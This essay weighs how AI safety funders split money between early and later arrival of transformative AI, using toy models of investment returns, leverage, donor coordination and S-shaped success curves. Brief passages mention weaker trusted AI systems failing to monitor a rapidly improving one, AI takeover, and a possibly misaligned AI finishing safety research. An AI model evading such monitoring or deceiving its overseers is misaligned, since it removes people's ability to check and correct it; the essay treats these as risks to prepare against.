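| Direct research | 1 | 0.13 |
| Investment at 8% | 2 | 0.27 |
| Recruitment that grows as fast as the field | 7.5 | 1 |

For someone certain that AI is nine years away, investing the dollar is twice as good as spending it on direct research now, however fast the field grows. Recruitment is even better if the recruits bring in others at the rate the second model assumes. The top row shows the first model, leaving out relevance, and the bottom row shows the second.

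Returns may diminish less steeply. If the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the saved dollar does 0.73 times as much good, and saving breaks even at an investment return of about 12% a year instead of 25%.

Some people expect returns far above 8%. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with Tom Davidson, that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. He would spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI and AI workers can replace the staff who are hard to hire today. His argument supports saving even if AI arrives soon, so it shouldn't count as evidence for favouring later arrival.

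A high return doesn't satisfy the condition if other donors earn it too. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, points out that the future donors who believe in transformative AI already own shares in it. She imagines a donor who could supply half of all funding this year by giving $1 billion. If he waits until his money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and his $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

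Her numbers are illustrative, but the donors she has in mind exist. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of safety money depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Peter McCluskey, an investor who commented on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), says the prospect that others will give more has a strong influence on his own donations.

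Dickens usually assumes a return of 5% a year after inflation, but a reader suggested 50% to 100% for specialist AI funds. The reader cited the funds' record and argued that industries worth perhaps 3% of all capital today could become most of it, a rise of about thirtyfold. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are weak evidence of more to come. Historically, shares that did especially well over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

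AI shares have a further drawback for anyone saving for later arrival. They should do best if AI progress is fast and worst if it stalls. A stall is one of the main ways for AI to arrive late, so the savings could lose most of their value in the scenario they were meant for. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted put the question to Claude, Anthropic's AI, which answered 10%, and that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several large safety funders are heavily exposed. A funder saving for 2045 might therefore do better with investments less tied to AI, although their lower returns make the condition harder to meet.

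Models that include investment growth haven't generally supported holding off on spending. In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens recommended investing everything while human-level AI was very unlikely within the decade, but spending about 3% of capital a year once the median date was within a few decades. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, and estimated that actual spending was no more than 3%. Both models were published when most people expected human-level AI to arrive later than they do now.

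### Things that take years to build

The condition on savings is hard to meet, so the case for later arrival depends largely on things that money can't buy quickly. An inspection system for data centres, for example, might need a measurement method, a trial, a treaty and trained inspectors, in that order. At two years a step, it would take eight years, so the leverage of money spent on it is close to zero if AI arrives in 2028 but may be very high if AI arrives in 2036.

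Some steps depend on the physical world. In a reply to Carol N, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, gave the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Crops take a season to grow regardless of how much money is spent.

New organisations also need time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders, as Carol N notes. Many people working on AI safety are early in their careers, and a junior official in 2027 could be running a department by 2040.

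Waiting should also improve a funder's judgement, because she can foresee more as AI gets closer. By 2032, she will know which companies are ahead and which safety methods failed. But some of that knowledge comes only from making grants. A funder who makes ten grants now can see which worked and make better ones later, while one who saves everything will know what others have learned but have little experience of making grants.

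So these gains favour both later arrival and immediate spending. MacAskill partly agrees. He wouldn't cut giving to zero, and he thinks spending now on the ability to give well later will often look best. Carol N replies that such spending is hard to tell apart from ordinary grants, since an ordinary grant also builds an organisation and teaches the funder something. They differ greatly on how much a large donor should spend before the end of 2029. In a draft, MacAskill suggests 5% of the donor's current philanthropic budget, while Carol N suggests 30% to 50%.

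The same projects can suffer if funders wait. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for bolder funding, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things a dollar in 2028 can't, because political openings close and young people choose careers. If AI arrives in 2045, the point about careers still holds, but the point about politics is weaker because several more presidential elections would come first.

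### Research that AI could finish

Some AI safety research would take people decades. Examples are *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals, and *decision theory*, which asks how such a system should choose. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that this work has some value even if AI arrives in 2028.

AI may be able to do research before it becomes powerful enough to take over. People could then ask it to complete their unfinished theories. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory lets human researchers point the AI in a direction they have reason to trust. Without one, the AI has to decide for itself which questions matter, so people have to rely more on its judgement. Nesov therefore thinks the most useful work now is making partial progress and clearing up confusions.

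If he is right, much of what people build for later arrival also has some value under early arrival, so it matters less which of the two they favour. His premise that AI will be able to take up research seems more likely to be true than it did in 2025, since METR found in November that AI was already doing much of the research at Anthropic.

Readers raised several objections. Someone has to decide to have the AI finish the theory, and the leaders of an AI company may never have heard of it or may not respect it. Another reader answered that outsiders could do the work themselves, because companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best. But the companies own most of the computing power, and they might stop selling access once a model became dangerous or more profitable to keep. If progress is accelerating, a model three months behind the best could be far weaker. Someone working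 on long-horizon theory would then need both to make progress on it and to persuade an AI company that it was worth finishing.

One reader guessed that early arrival makes long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from testing current systems or working on policy. For a funder who gives early arrival a 30% chance, a project that keeps a tenth of its value in that case is worth only about 4% more than an otherwise identical one that keeps none. If the project kept all of its value, it would be worth 43% more. The conclusion therefore depends on how much value the research keeps if AI arrives early, which both sides can only guess.

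The same reader worried that a mistaken theory could do harm by misdirecting AI researchers, and that people who have spent years on theory have an obvious motive to believe it will still be useful. That motive is a reason to want evidence from outside the group, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

A more serious problem is that the AI that finishes the work may itself be misaligned, and people would be relying on it for the research meant to make AI trustworthy. One reply was that it is most valuable to prepare ways to check an answer and information about whether an approach can work at all. This would favour precise statements of a problem over rough drafts of a solution. If researchers can write down what a correct proof would establish, they can check a proof without trusting whoever found it, but they can't do this for a vague idea about human values.

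Even if AI completes the theories, it may not help much with things that take calendar time. Someone in the discussion compared them to research on ageing, where a powerful AI would still need records that people had spent decades collecting. MacAskill has a similar worry about his own proposal, because giving money away well on a huge scale might depend on a sequence of real-world lessons that no amount of thinking can speed up. So Nesov's argument is a much better defence of theoretical research than of treaties or young institutions.

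### What can go wrong in the meantime

A movement can collapse before AI arrives. Ord thought reducing that risk was a particularly important kind of self-improvement, and he warned that growing too fast could increase the risk or change what the movement valued. If a field doubles every year, at least half its members joined within the past year, and they may not share the aims of the people who paid to recruit them.

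Savers can also drift from their original aims, since a donor who plans to give in 2040 may have different values by then or prefer to keep the money. Forethought discusses ways for donors to bind themselves, such as handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. That protects the original purpose, but donors wait partly to learn more and change their plans, and a strict constitution would prevent some of those changes.

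If there is a 5% chance each year that a fund loses its purpose, an 8% return falls to an expected 2.6%. Over nine years, a saved dollar then grows to an expected 1.26 instead of 2, and the 0.27 in the earlier example falls to 0.17. A collapse among other funders would make saving more valuable. If there is a 10% chance that everyone else's total will still be at today's level in nine years, so that the saved dollar would do twice as much good as one spent now, the 0.27 rises to 0.44. But this helps only savers whose money survives, and a single crash could ruin all funders if they all hold AI shares.

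Other catastrophes may also come first. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people may not be around to face later risks, or that an unforeseen event may ruin long preparations. In the full version of his models, p(L) is the chance of facing the later problem, so the risk that a war or pandemic prevents this should already lower p(L), and a separate discount would count that risk twice.

The discount is probably small anyway. A 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe each year adds up to about 4% over nine years. The discount would be larger if, as Denkenberger thinks, the risks of nuclear war and pandemics get a lot higher close to the arrival of human-level AI. But growth in everyone else's spending is a much bigger problem for a saver than any plausible rate of unrelated disasters. Growth of 25% a year reduces the value of a saved dollar as much as a 20% annual chance of losing it would.

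Saving money is also harder to justify if AI arrives early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a passage that Denkenberger quoted in reply to Carol N, argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible. Afterwards, he thinks, the donor will be dead, or humanity will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N thinks MacAskill differs because he sees more to gain from improving a future in which humanity survives. Mowshowitz accepts hedging across possible futures. His objection to saving is also much weaker if AI is twenty years away, since a funder would then have many years to spend the savings before any of his three outcomes.

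## The case for spreading money across arrival dates

A funder who finds some truth in both cases could prepare for both early and later arrival. Ord (2026) argues for something close to this in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks the evidence can't pin down when transformative AI will arrive, so nobody should plan around one date or join a camp that favours early or late arrival.

He gives two reasons. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that they see more clearly than almost everyone who holds a different view. The second is that individual forecasters are unsure themselves. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 gave AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, because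 it was the most likely, would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

In April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts were getting earlier and closer together, though it still called the uncertainty irreducible. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead thought his model was too confident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree widely about the chance of arrival before 2029, even after METR's assessment in November. A funder who trusted both equally would put that chance at 35% or a little more, which is far too uncertain to ignore either possibility.

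### Hedging or betting

Hedging against early arrival means giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares them to officials in a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect it in ten years or more. The officials can't plan only for the later date. They need an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and they should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them.

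Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. He thinks they hedge strongly and may even be betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure because it's hard to see everything the field is doing. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of such a bet, in which people give up projects that might peak around 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse.

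A reader of Ord's essay noticed the reverse, writing that plenty of people research problems other than alignment but almost none of them ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Both observations could be right about different parts of the field. Nobody seems to have counted how much money or work goes to each arrival period, so Ord's charge of over-betting is a suspicion for now.

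### The world in 2035

If AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same president, companies and technology as when he wrote. By 2035 much of that could have changed. The transformer was less than nine years old when he was writing, and another nine years could bring an equally large change. A crash might have wiped out today's leading AI companies. China might have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls, or invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment might be above 10%, with voters furious about AI. People who spent a decade warning about AI might have lost credibility because nothing had happened yet.

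This affects which projects a funder should support in case AI arrives later. Ord says that building a European alternative to an American AI project is pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important project if AI is ten years away. He also warns against giving up principles to please the people who run companies and governments now, since they may not be in charge when it matters.

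But a world that different is also harder to prepare for. *Timelines to what?* notes that research aimed at later arrival has two disadvantages. More people will eventually work on the problem, and the researcher has to guess what the AI will be like. A master's degree has only the first disadvantage, since the graduate can apply it to whatever the world looks like after 2029. So money meant for later arrival seems safer in people and institutions that can change direction than in detailed plans for 2035.

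### A book that might come too late

Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AI might arrive too soon. After it came out, he thought there was no time to write another, which he now considers a mistake. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, publishing delays and a year or more for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

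A 20% discount is small compared with the differences in impact between projects. In the interview, Ord says that even a 50% loss would be easy to accept for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. He thinks people overreact because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether the decision was good.

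But the 80% leaves out leverage, as Ord concedes. Safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and he says this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Suppose leverage is three times as high if AI arrives within five years, and compare the book with a quick project that does as much good as typical spending whether AI arrives early or late. The quick project scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and the book scores 0.8, so the book is worth 57% as much. If early arrival has a 50% chance, the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the book is worth 25% as much. To be worth writing, it would then have to do four times as much good as the quick project when AI arrives late.

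Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays the best about half the time after these adjustments. He gives examples of slow work that has succeeded. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more, has over 10,000 members. AI governance was an obscure idea when he first heard of it ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work on it.

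Those are two of the successes, however, and a funder has to choose before knowing which projects will succeed. A new movement that would do 100 times as much good as a quick grant if it succeeded easily clears a hurdle of four when its chance of success is 1 in 10, but falls short when the chance is 1 in 50.

### How to split a billion dollars

The argument so far doesn't show that one funder should pay for both kinds of work. Splitting her money makes sense only if she has enough to drive down the returns on whatever she funds first.

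Suppose a funder has $1 billion. Early arrival has a 30% chance, and other people will have spent $2 billion by then. Later arrival has a 70% chance, and any money she saves will have doubled. Success is worth the same at both dates, and returns are logarithmic, the rule that Cotton-Barratt used for problems of unknown difficulty. If she spends x billion on the early scenario, and others will have spent y billion by the later date, she wants to make this as large as possible:

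0.3 × ln(2 + x) + 0.7 × ln(y + 2 × (1 − x))

The next dollar is worth 0.3 ÷ (2 + x) in the early scenario and 1.4 ÷ (y + 2 × (1 − x)) in the later one. The 1.4 is the 70% probability times two, because each saved dollar becomes two dollars.

If y is 20, the first dollar is worth 0.15 in the early scenario and about 0.06 in the later one. Once she has put the whole billion into the early scenario, another dollar there is worth 0.10, but a saved dollar is worth only 0.07, so she saves nothing.

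If y is 8, the first dollar is worth 0.15 in the early scenario and 0.14 in the later one. After she spends $0.1 billion on the early scenario, both values are about 0.143, so she should save the other $0.9 billion.

| Others' spending by the later date | Spend on early arrival | Save for later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| $8 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
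| $10 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $12 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $14 billion or more | $1 billion | nothing |

Her forecast of when AI will arrive is the same in every row, yet a modest change in what she expects other donors to spend takes her from saving everything to saving nothing. Nobody can forecast other donors' spending that precisely. If she thinks $8 billion and $20 billion are equally likely, the best plan is to spend about $0.63 billion on the early scenario. She can't use the average of $14 billion, which would have her save nothing, because it leaves out the chance that the field stays small.

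A funder can miss the best split and still do almost as much good. When others will have spent $10 billion, the best split does about 5% more good than saving everything and 10% more than spending it all on early arrival. The loss can be larger further from this middle case. If others will have spent $20 billion, a funder who saves everything does little more than half the good she could have done.

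The case for splitting also depends on having a lot of money. A donor with $10 million barely changes the returns on whatever he funds, so in this example he should split his money only if others' later spending falls between about $9.31 billion and $9.38 billion. Otherwise, he should put it all on one arrival date.

### When early work is still useful later

The calculations so far assume that money spent on one scenario does nothing for the other. This simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic, as Cotton-Barratt said of a similar assumption in his own model. A method developed to catch deceptive AI systems in 2028 may still work in 2036.

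Suppose others will have spent $8 billion, and some share of each dollar spent on early arrival is still useful if AI comes later.

| Share still useful later | Spend on early arrival |
|---|---|
| None | $0.10 billion |
| 25% | $0.31 billion |
| 50% | $0.60 billion |
| 75% or more | $1 billion |

If three-quarters of the value of early-focused work carries over to later arrival, the funder should put all her money into that work, even though she thinks later arrival is more than twice as likely. But the carry-over can also be negative. If each dollar spent on early-focused work undid 15 cents' worth of later work, she should spend nothing on early-focused work.

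In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt expected most work aimed at early arrival to transfer well and do little harm if AI came later. He thought work aimed at later arrival would usually transfer less well if AI came early. This seems right for many pairs of projects. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors would help whether AI came early or late, as would American regulation of AI companies. Persuading school pupils to study AI safety would do almost nothing by 2028.

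Forethought adds that research aimed at early AI arrival builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. These researchers may well stay useful longer than their results. If AI in 2036 works quite differently, techniques fitted to today's language models could be useless, but the researchers who developed them would still know how to run a safety team. By contrast, money spent on winning over one official might have no lasting effect once she leaves office.

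Greenblatt's claim about harm is more contentious. When Ord posted *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early arrival to justify getting to the front of AI development to try to make it safe, and then push the front forward. Another reader replied that the advice wasn't for staff at AI companies, who he thought had no power to change the outcome. The first reader answered that the same reasoning also motivates people who fund those companies in the hope of reducing risk.

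The objection is serious for a funder thinking of investing in an AI developer, but it has little force against paying for independent tests of AI systems. A grantmaker can fund those tests without investing in a developer.

Work focused on early arrival could also damage the field's credibility, as Cotton-Barratt feared. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. A funder can limit the damage by supporting groups that say AI could arrive soon without promising that it will.

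### Early work now, later work afterwards

One argument for putting early arrival first applies even if none of the work carries over to later arrival. Work for early arrival has to happen now, and if AI doesn't arrive early, people can prepare for later arrival then. Oscar Delaney calls this option value in *What timelines to act on* (2026).

In a toy example from 2023, a planner has 500 people, and nobody else will ever work on the problem. AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal odds. If it doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 will spend the next decade preparing for 2043.

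If the planner splits the 500 staff evenly at the start, the 2033 scenario gets 2,500 person-years of work and the 2043 scenario gets 7,500. To give them equal amounts, the planner has to put all 500 people on the 2033 scenario for the whole first decade.

Equal amounts of work for each date give the best chance of success if returns are logarithmic and the dates are equally likely, but not necessarily otherwise. If the early date has only a 30% chance, it should get 30% of the 10,000 person-years available over the two decades, or 3,000. That is 60% of all the work in the first decade. If the staff will double in 2033, that share rises to 90%. So early arrival can deserve most of the present effort even when it's fairly unlikely and its only advantage is coming first.

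Unlike the planner, who gains nothing by holding staff back, a funder can save money for later. In the billion-dollar example, each dollar spent on early arrival leaves two fewer for later arrival, which is why a 30% chance of early arrival could justify spending anything from nothing to the whole billion.

Some funders are closer to the planner's position. A government department that loses its unspent budget each year can't save for 2040, so the sequencing argument applies to it almost unchanged. The argument also applies to a foundation's staff, who can assess only a limited number of grants each year regardless of the endowment's size.

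The argument fails for projects that need an early start. Forethought points out that not all work for later arrival can be "costlessly deferred". One of its examples is supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may need years to reach a position where they can affect AI policy. Another is helping to build an AI safety community in China, which would be slow and would matter more the later AI arrives. In the planner's case, work on a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate and put into force has to begin by 2028 for the treaty to be ready by 2043. The planner won't know until 2033 whether AI arrives that year, which is five years too late to start.

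A funder can therefore ask what harm a delay would do. If a team could write the same report in 2030 at the same price, there's little reason to pay for it now. But if waiting until 2030 would mean no treaty was ready in time, she should consider paying for the first steps today. These may be cheap compared with the whole project, since a treaty needs a few verification experts long before it needs a thousand inspectors.

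### Different people, different dates

Money can be spread across arrival dates even if some people or grants are useful at only some of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, such as standards for evaluating AI systems. But in 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it might be better to have separate efforts for early and later arrival than to look for one strategy that handles both well.

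Whether an all-round grant is better than a specialised one depends on how much effectiveness it loses by being useful at every date. With the first example's leverage weights of 56% for the early scenario and 44% for the later one, a grant that does 60% as much good as typical spending in both scenarios scores 0.60. A specialised grant that matches typical spending in the early scenario and does nothing in the later one scores slightly less, at 0.56. If specialising made that grant 10% more effective in the early scenario, it would score about 0.62 and be the better choice.

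Delaney thinks people should specialise even when they share a forecast. Someone at a leading AI company or in a key government post can do a lot if AI arrives very soon. A high-school student can't, so she should plan for a later date, however likely she thinks early arrival is. He adds that policy inside AI companies can matter very quickly, while domestic policy in China matters more if AI takes longer, and American government policy matters at nearly every date.

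For the field as a whole, Delaney finds the reasons to favour early arrival slightly stronger. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th-percentile date, by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date falls before 2029 for Kokotajlo and after the start of 2029 for Erdil. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and says that in principle people should weigh their impact across every date.

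In the interview, Ord also recommends specialising. He says people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't drop it because AI might come first. He wants somebody to prepare for each plausible arrival date. He objects to a person treating one date as certain while everyone else makes the same bet.

Small donors can easily make this mistake. Imagine that the billion dollars in the earlier example belongs to 100 donors with $10 million each, and that others will have spent $10 billion by the later date. Before any of the 100 has given, the next dollar is worth 0.15 in the early scenario and 0.14 in the later one. If they each make this comparison separately, they will all fund early arrival and together do about 9% less good than they could have. They would do the most good if 40 funded early arrival and 60 saved. They could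 arrange this split by telling one another their plans, and the 40 should probably be those who know people ready to start work now.

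## Whether riskier scenarios offer more room for improvement

The examples so far ignore how dangerous each scenario is. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, ten times as much work adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success whether that chance starts at 5% or 65%. Greenblatt counts danger as a reason to favour early-arrival scenarios. But a funder could believe that AI would be far more dangerous if it arrived in 2028 than in 2045, and still favour the 2045 scenario because she expects her money to do more good there.

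### Why early arrival looks riskier

If AI arrives early, people will have had fewer years to do safety research, pass laws and get used to working with AI. Takeoff will probably be faster too. Forethought points out that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI takes longer to arrive and improves more slowly afterwards. Arrival in 2028 would therefore suggest that improvements come easily. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest of these to change and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would probably depend mostly on software, while a later one might have to wait for chip factories to be built.

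A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because many plans for preventing AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computers from attack. If the strongest AI improves enormously in three months, the weaker systems may be too far behind to detect what it is doing. Officials would also have only three months to react.

In November 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus (2022) put the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) at 50% if human-level AI arrived in 2025–2029. The figure was 28% for arrival in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These numbers are weak evidence, since the question stays open until 2125 and nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction.

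In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), risk falls much more gradually. Its guess is that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point. That would make the risk 44% in 2028 and 36% in 2036. Delay could also increase the risk. A war might make countries less careful, or chips might accumulate until a new algorithm could suddenly use them all, which would make takeoff faster.

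Early arrival may also be safer than it looks. Today's AI systems learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. Forethought thinks this makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values, and that it would be much harder with an AI that had learned everything by playing strategy games such as StarCraft. The earlier AI arrives, the more likely it is to come from today's methods, so if those methods are safer, the early scenarios are less risky.

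But a system can understand human values without acting on them. Developers also train their systems by rewarding success at tasks, and the more they rely on this, the closer those systems come to the StarCraft case. Forethought still thinks later arrival is quite likely to be safer overall. The argument is most worrying for scenarios in which today's methods stop improving and AI arrives late because researchers had to replace them with unfamiliar ones.

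### From risk to leverage

Let Q be the chance that AI's arrival goes well in a given scenario, after everyone else has done their work. Some interventions remove a fixed share of the risk that remains. For example, a safety test might catch one in a hundred of the AI systems that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. If the risk is 95%, the test removes 0.95 percentage points of it. If the risk is 10%, it removes only 0.1. The value of this kind of intervention is proportional to

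1 − Q

and is highest where the situation is worst.

Other kinds of preparation work only in combination. A method for spotting deceptive AI achieves little if the company has no staff who understand the results, no safer system to use instead and no willingness to stop. Adding one of these barely changes the outcome in a world that lacks them all, and AI's arrival will probably go well anyway in a world that has nearly all of them. The *success curve*, which links how prepared the world is to the chance that AI's arrival goes well, is then S-shaped, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top.

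A common formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (S − S₀)))

S is the level of preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives even odds, and k sets how steep the curve is. The slope at any point is k × Q × (1 − Q), so if k is the same in both scenarios, the value of a little more preparation is proportional to

Q × (1 − Q)

which peaks when Q is 50%. On this curve, each unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Improving odds of 1 to 19 by 1% adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, while improving odds of 9 to 1 by 1% adds about 0.09.

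Suppose Q is 5% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives later. The fixed-share rule favours the early scenario by 0.95 to 0.10, or 9.5 to 1. With the same estimates, the S-curve favours the later scenario by 0.09 to 0.0475, or about 1.9 to 1. If Q is 50% in the early scenario instead, both rules favour early arrival.

| Q if early | Q if later | Fixed share of risk, 1 − Q | S-curve, Q × (1 − Q) |
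|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | early, 9.5 to 1 | later, 1.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | early, 9 to 1 | equal |
| 50% | 90% | early, 5 to 1 | early, 2.8 to 1 |
| 80% | 95% | early, 4 to 1 | early, 3.4 to 1 |
| 2% | 20% | early, 1.2 to 1 | later, 8.2 to 1 |

On the S-curve, a little more preparation does more good in the riskier scenario if the two scenarios' chances of success add up to more than 100%, and more good in the safer one if they add up to less. This is because Q × (1 − Q) for the riskier scenario minus Q × (1 − Q) for the safer one equals the gap between the chances multiplied by the amount by which their sum exceeds 1.

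The Metaculus estimates imply a 50% chance of success if AI arrives in 2025–2029 and 72% if it arrives in the 2030s. This gives early arrival an advantage of only 1.2 to 1 on the S-curve and 1.8 to 1 under the fixed-share rule. If risk falls by one percentage point a year from 50% in 2022, arrival in 2028 has an advantage over arrival in 2036 of 1.07 to 1 on the S-curve and 1.2 to 1 under the fixed-share rule. Levin gave the period before 2029 a multiplier of 3 compared with the years up to 2036. On these estimates, most of that multiplier would have to come from something other than risk, such as neglectedness.

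Neglectedness matters because the S-curve gives the value of a unit of preparedness, and a dollar can buy more preparedness in one scenario than in another. If preparedness rises with the logarithm of total work, a dollar buys ten times as much preparedness in a scenario that has received a tenth of the work. In the example with chances of 5% and 90%, a tenfold shortfall of work in the early scenario would turn a 1.9 to 1 advantage for later arrival into a 5.3 to 1 advantage for early arrival. A pessimist who wants to favour later arrival therefore has to believe either that the early scenario is close to hopeless or that it isn't very neglected.

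The size of the effort matters too, since Q × (1 − Q) applies only to small changes. Multiplying the odds by about 2.1 raises a 5% chance of success to 10% and a 90% chance to 95%, a gain of five points in each case. A larger multiple does more good in the early scenario, because it reaches the steep part of the curve, while the later scenario can gain at most ten points. A government that could multiply the odds by 20 should therefore prepare for early arrival, even though a small donor acting alone should favour the later scenario. A donor who expects the government to do this should use the resulting Q for early arrival, about 51%, and will then favour early arrival too.

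A 50% chance of AI going well doesn't guarantee high leverage, either. Cook and Corlouer distinguish worlds where AI will go well whatever people do, worlds where it will go badly whatever they do, and worlds where their work can change the result. Only the last kind should count when estimating Q for the curve. Someone might give early arrival a 50% chance of going well because she thinks making AI safe is either trivially easy or impossible. Her Q is at the peak, but if she is right, extra preparation would achieve nothing.

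### Optimists, pessimists and "playing to your outs"

An optimist about AI can have a good reason to concentrate on early arrival. Suppose he gives early arrival a 20% chance and puts the risk at 30% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives later. His overall risk is 10%, and 6 of those 10 percentage points come from early arrival. On the S-curve, a little more preparation does 4.4 times as much good in the early scenario as in the later one. After weighting by probability, the early scenario still gets slightly more than half the weight.

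A pessimist might agree with him about when AI will arrive but think it has a 1% chance of going well if it comes early and 15% if it comes later. On the S-curve, preparation then does about 13 times as much good in the later scenario, and the early scenario gets only 2% of the weight. In nearly all the futures that go well, AI arrives later, so she works on the later scenario.

People in this debate call the pessimist's approach "playing to your outs", a phrase Jeffrey Ladish took from the card game Magic: The Gathering in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). An out is a card that would let a losing player win. It's better for a player who is far behind to work out which draws could still win and play as if one of them is coming, even if it's unlikely, because limiting the damage each turn usually just delays the loss.

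Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought humanity was very likely doomed and had suggested that people try to improve the log odds of survival. Ladish agreed with the goal but found Yudkowsky's slogan, "dying with dignity", depressing. Log odds can give someone a sense of progress when doubling a tiny chance still leaves it tiny. But they can't be used to choose between arrival dates, because on the S-curve a unit of preparedness raises the log odds by the same amount whether the chance of survival is 5% or 90%. The expected number of extra lives saved depends on how much the probability itself changes.

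Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), which defends reprogenetics (the genetic engineering of future children), applies the idea to slow projects. He hopes some of these children would be intelligent enough to solve problems that today's researchers can't. He admits this would be almost totally useless if AI arrived within 15 years. But he thinks making AI safe is extremely hard, so if AI is coming in five years, "there just aren't many outs" in any case.

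He gives an example of what slow work might be worth. Suppose a project makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. It has then prevented a catastrophe in every future where AI would have arrived between those dates. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the chance that it arrives in that decade is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 5%

With a 10% chance each year, it is still about 1%. This assumes that AI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives before the world is safe. If it does so only half the time, the benefit is half as large.

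If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 41% chance of arriving within five years. Work aimed at those early scenarios would match the slow project if it raised the chance of success in them by 2.3 percentage points. The comparison therefore depends on whether the same money could do that, and Benson-Tilsen evidently thinks it couldn't.

The result is also very sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of arrival is 20% a year, which puts the median just over three years away, the slow project is worth only about a hundredth of a percentage point. But someone unsure about the rate shouldn't simply use the average, because a one in five chance that the true rate is 5% is enough to make the project worth about one percentage point. Benson-Tilsen doubts that early arrival is as likely as many people think, partly because he expects the most important research not to speed up much.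 He wrote this in August 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Readers of Ladish's essay objected that a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive advanced AI, or "outs". Someone playing to the only outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. She may also talk herself into a reckless plan because she believes nothing else can work. Ladish replied that people should spend much of their time looking for outs. He didn't know of any, but was working on things that an out might require.

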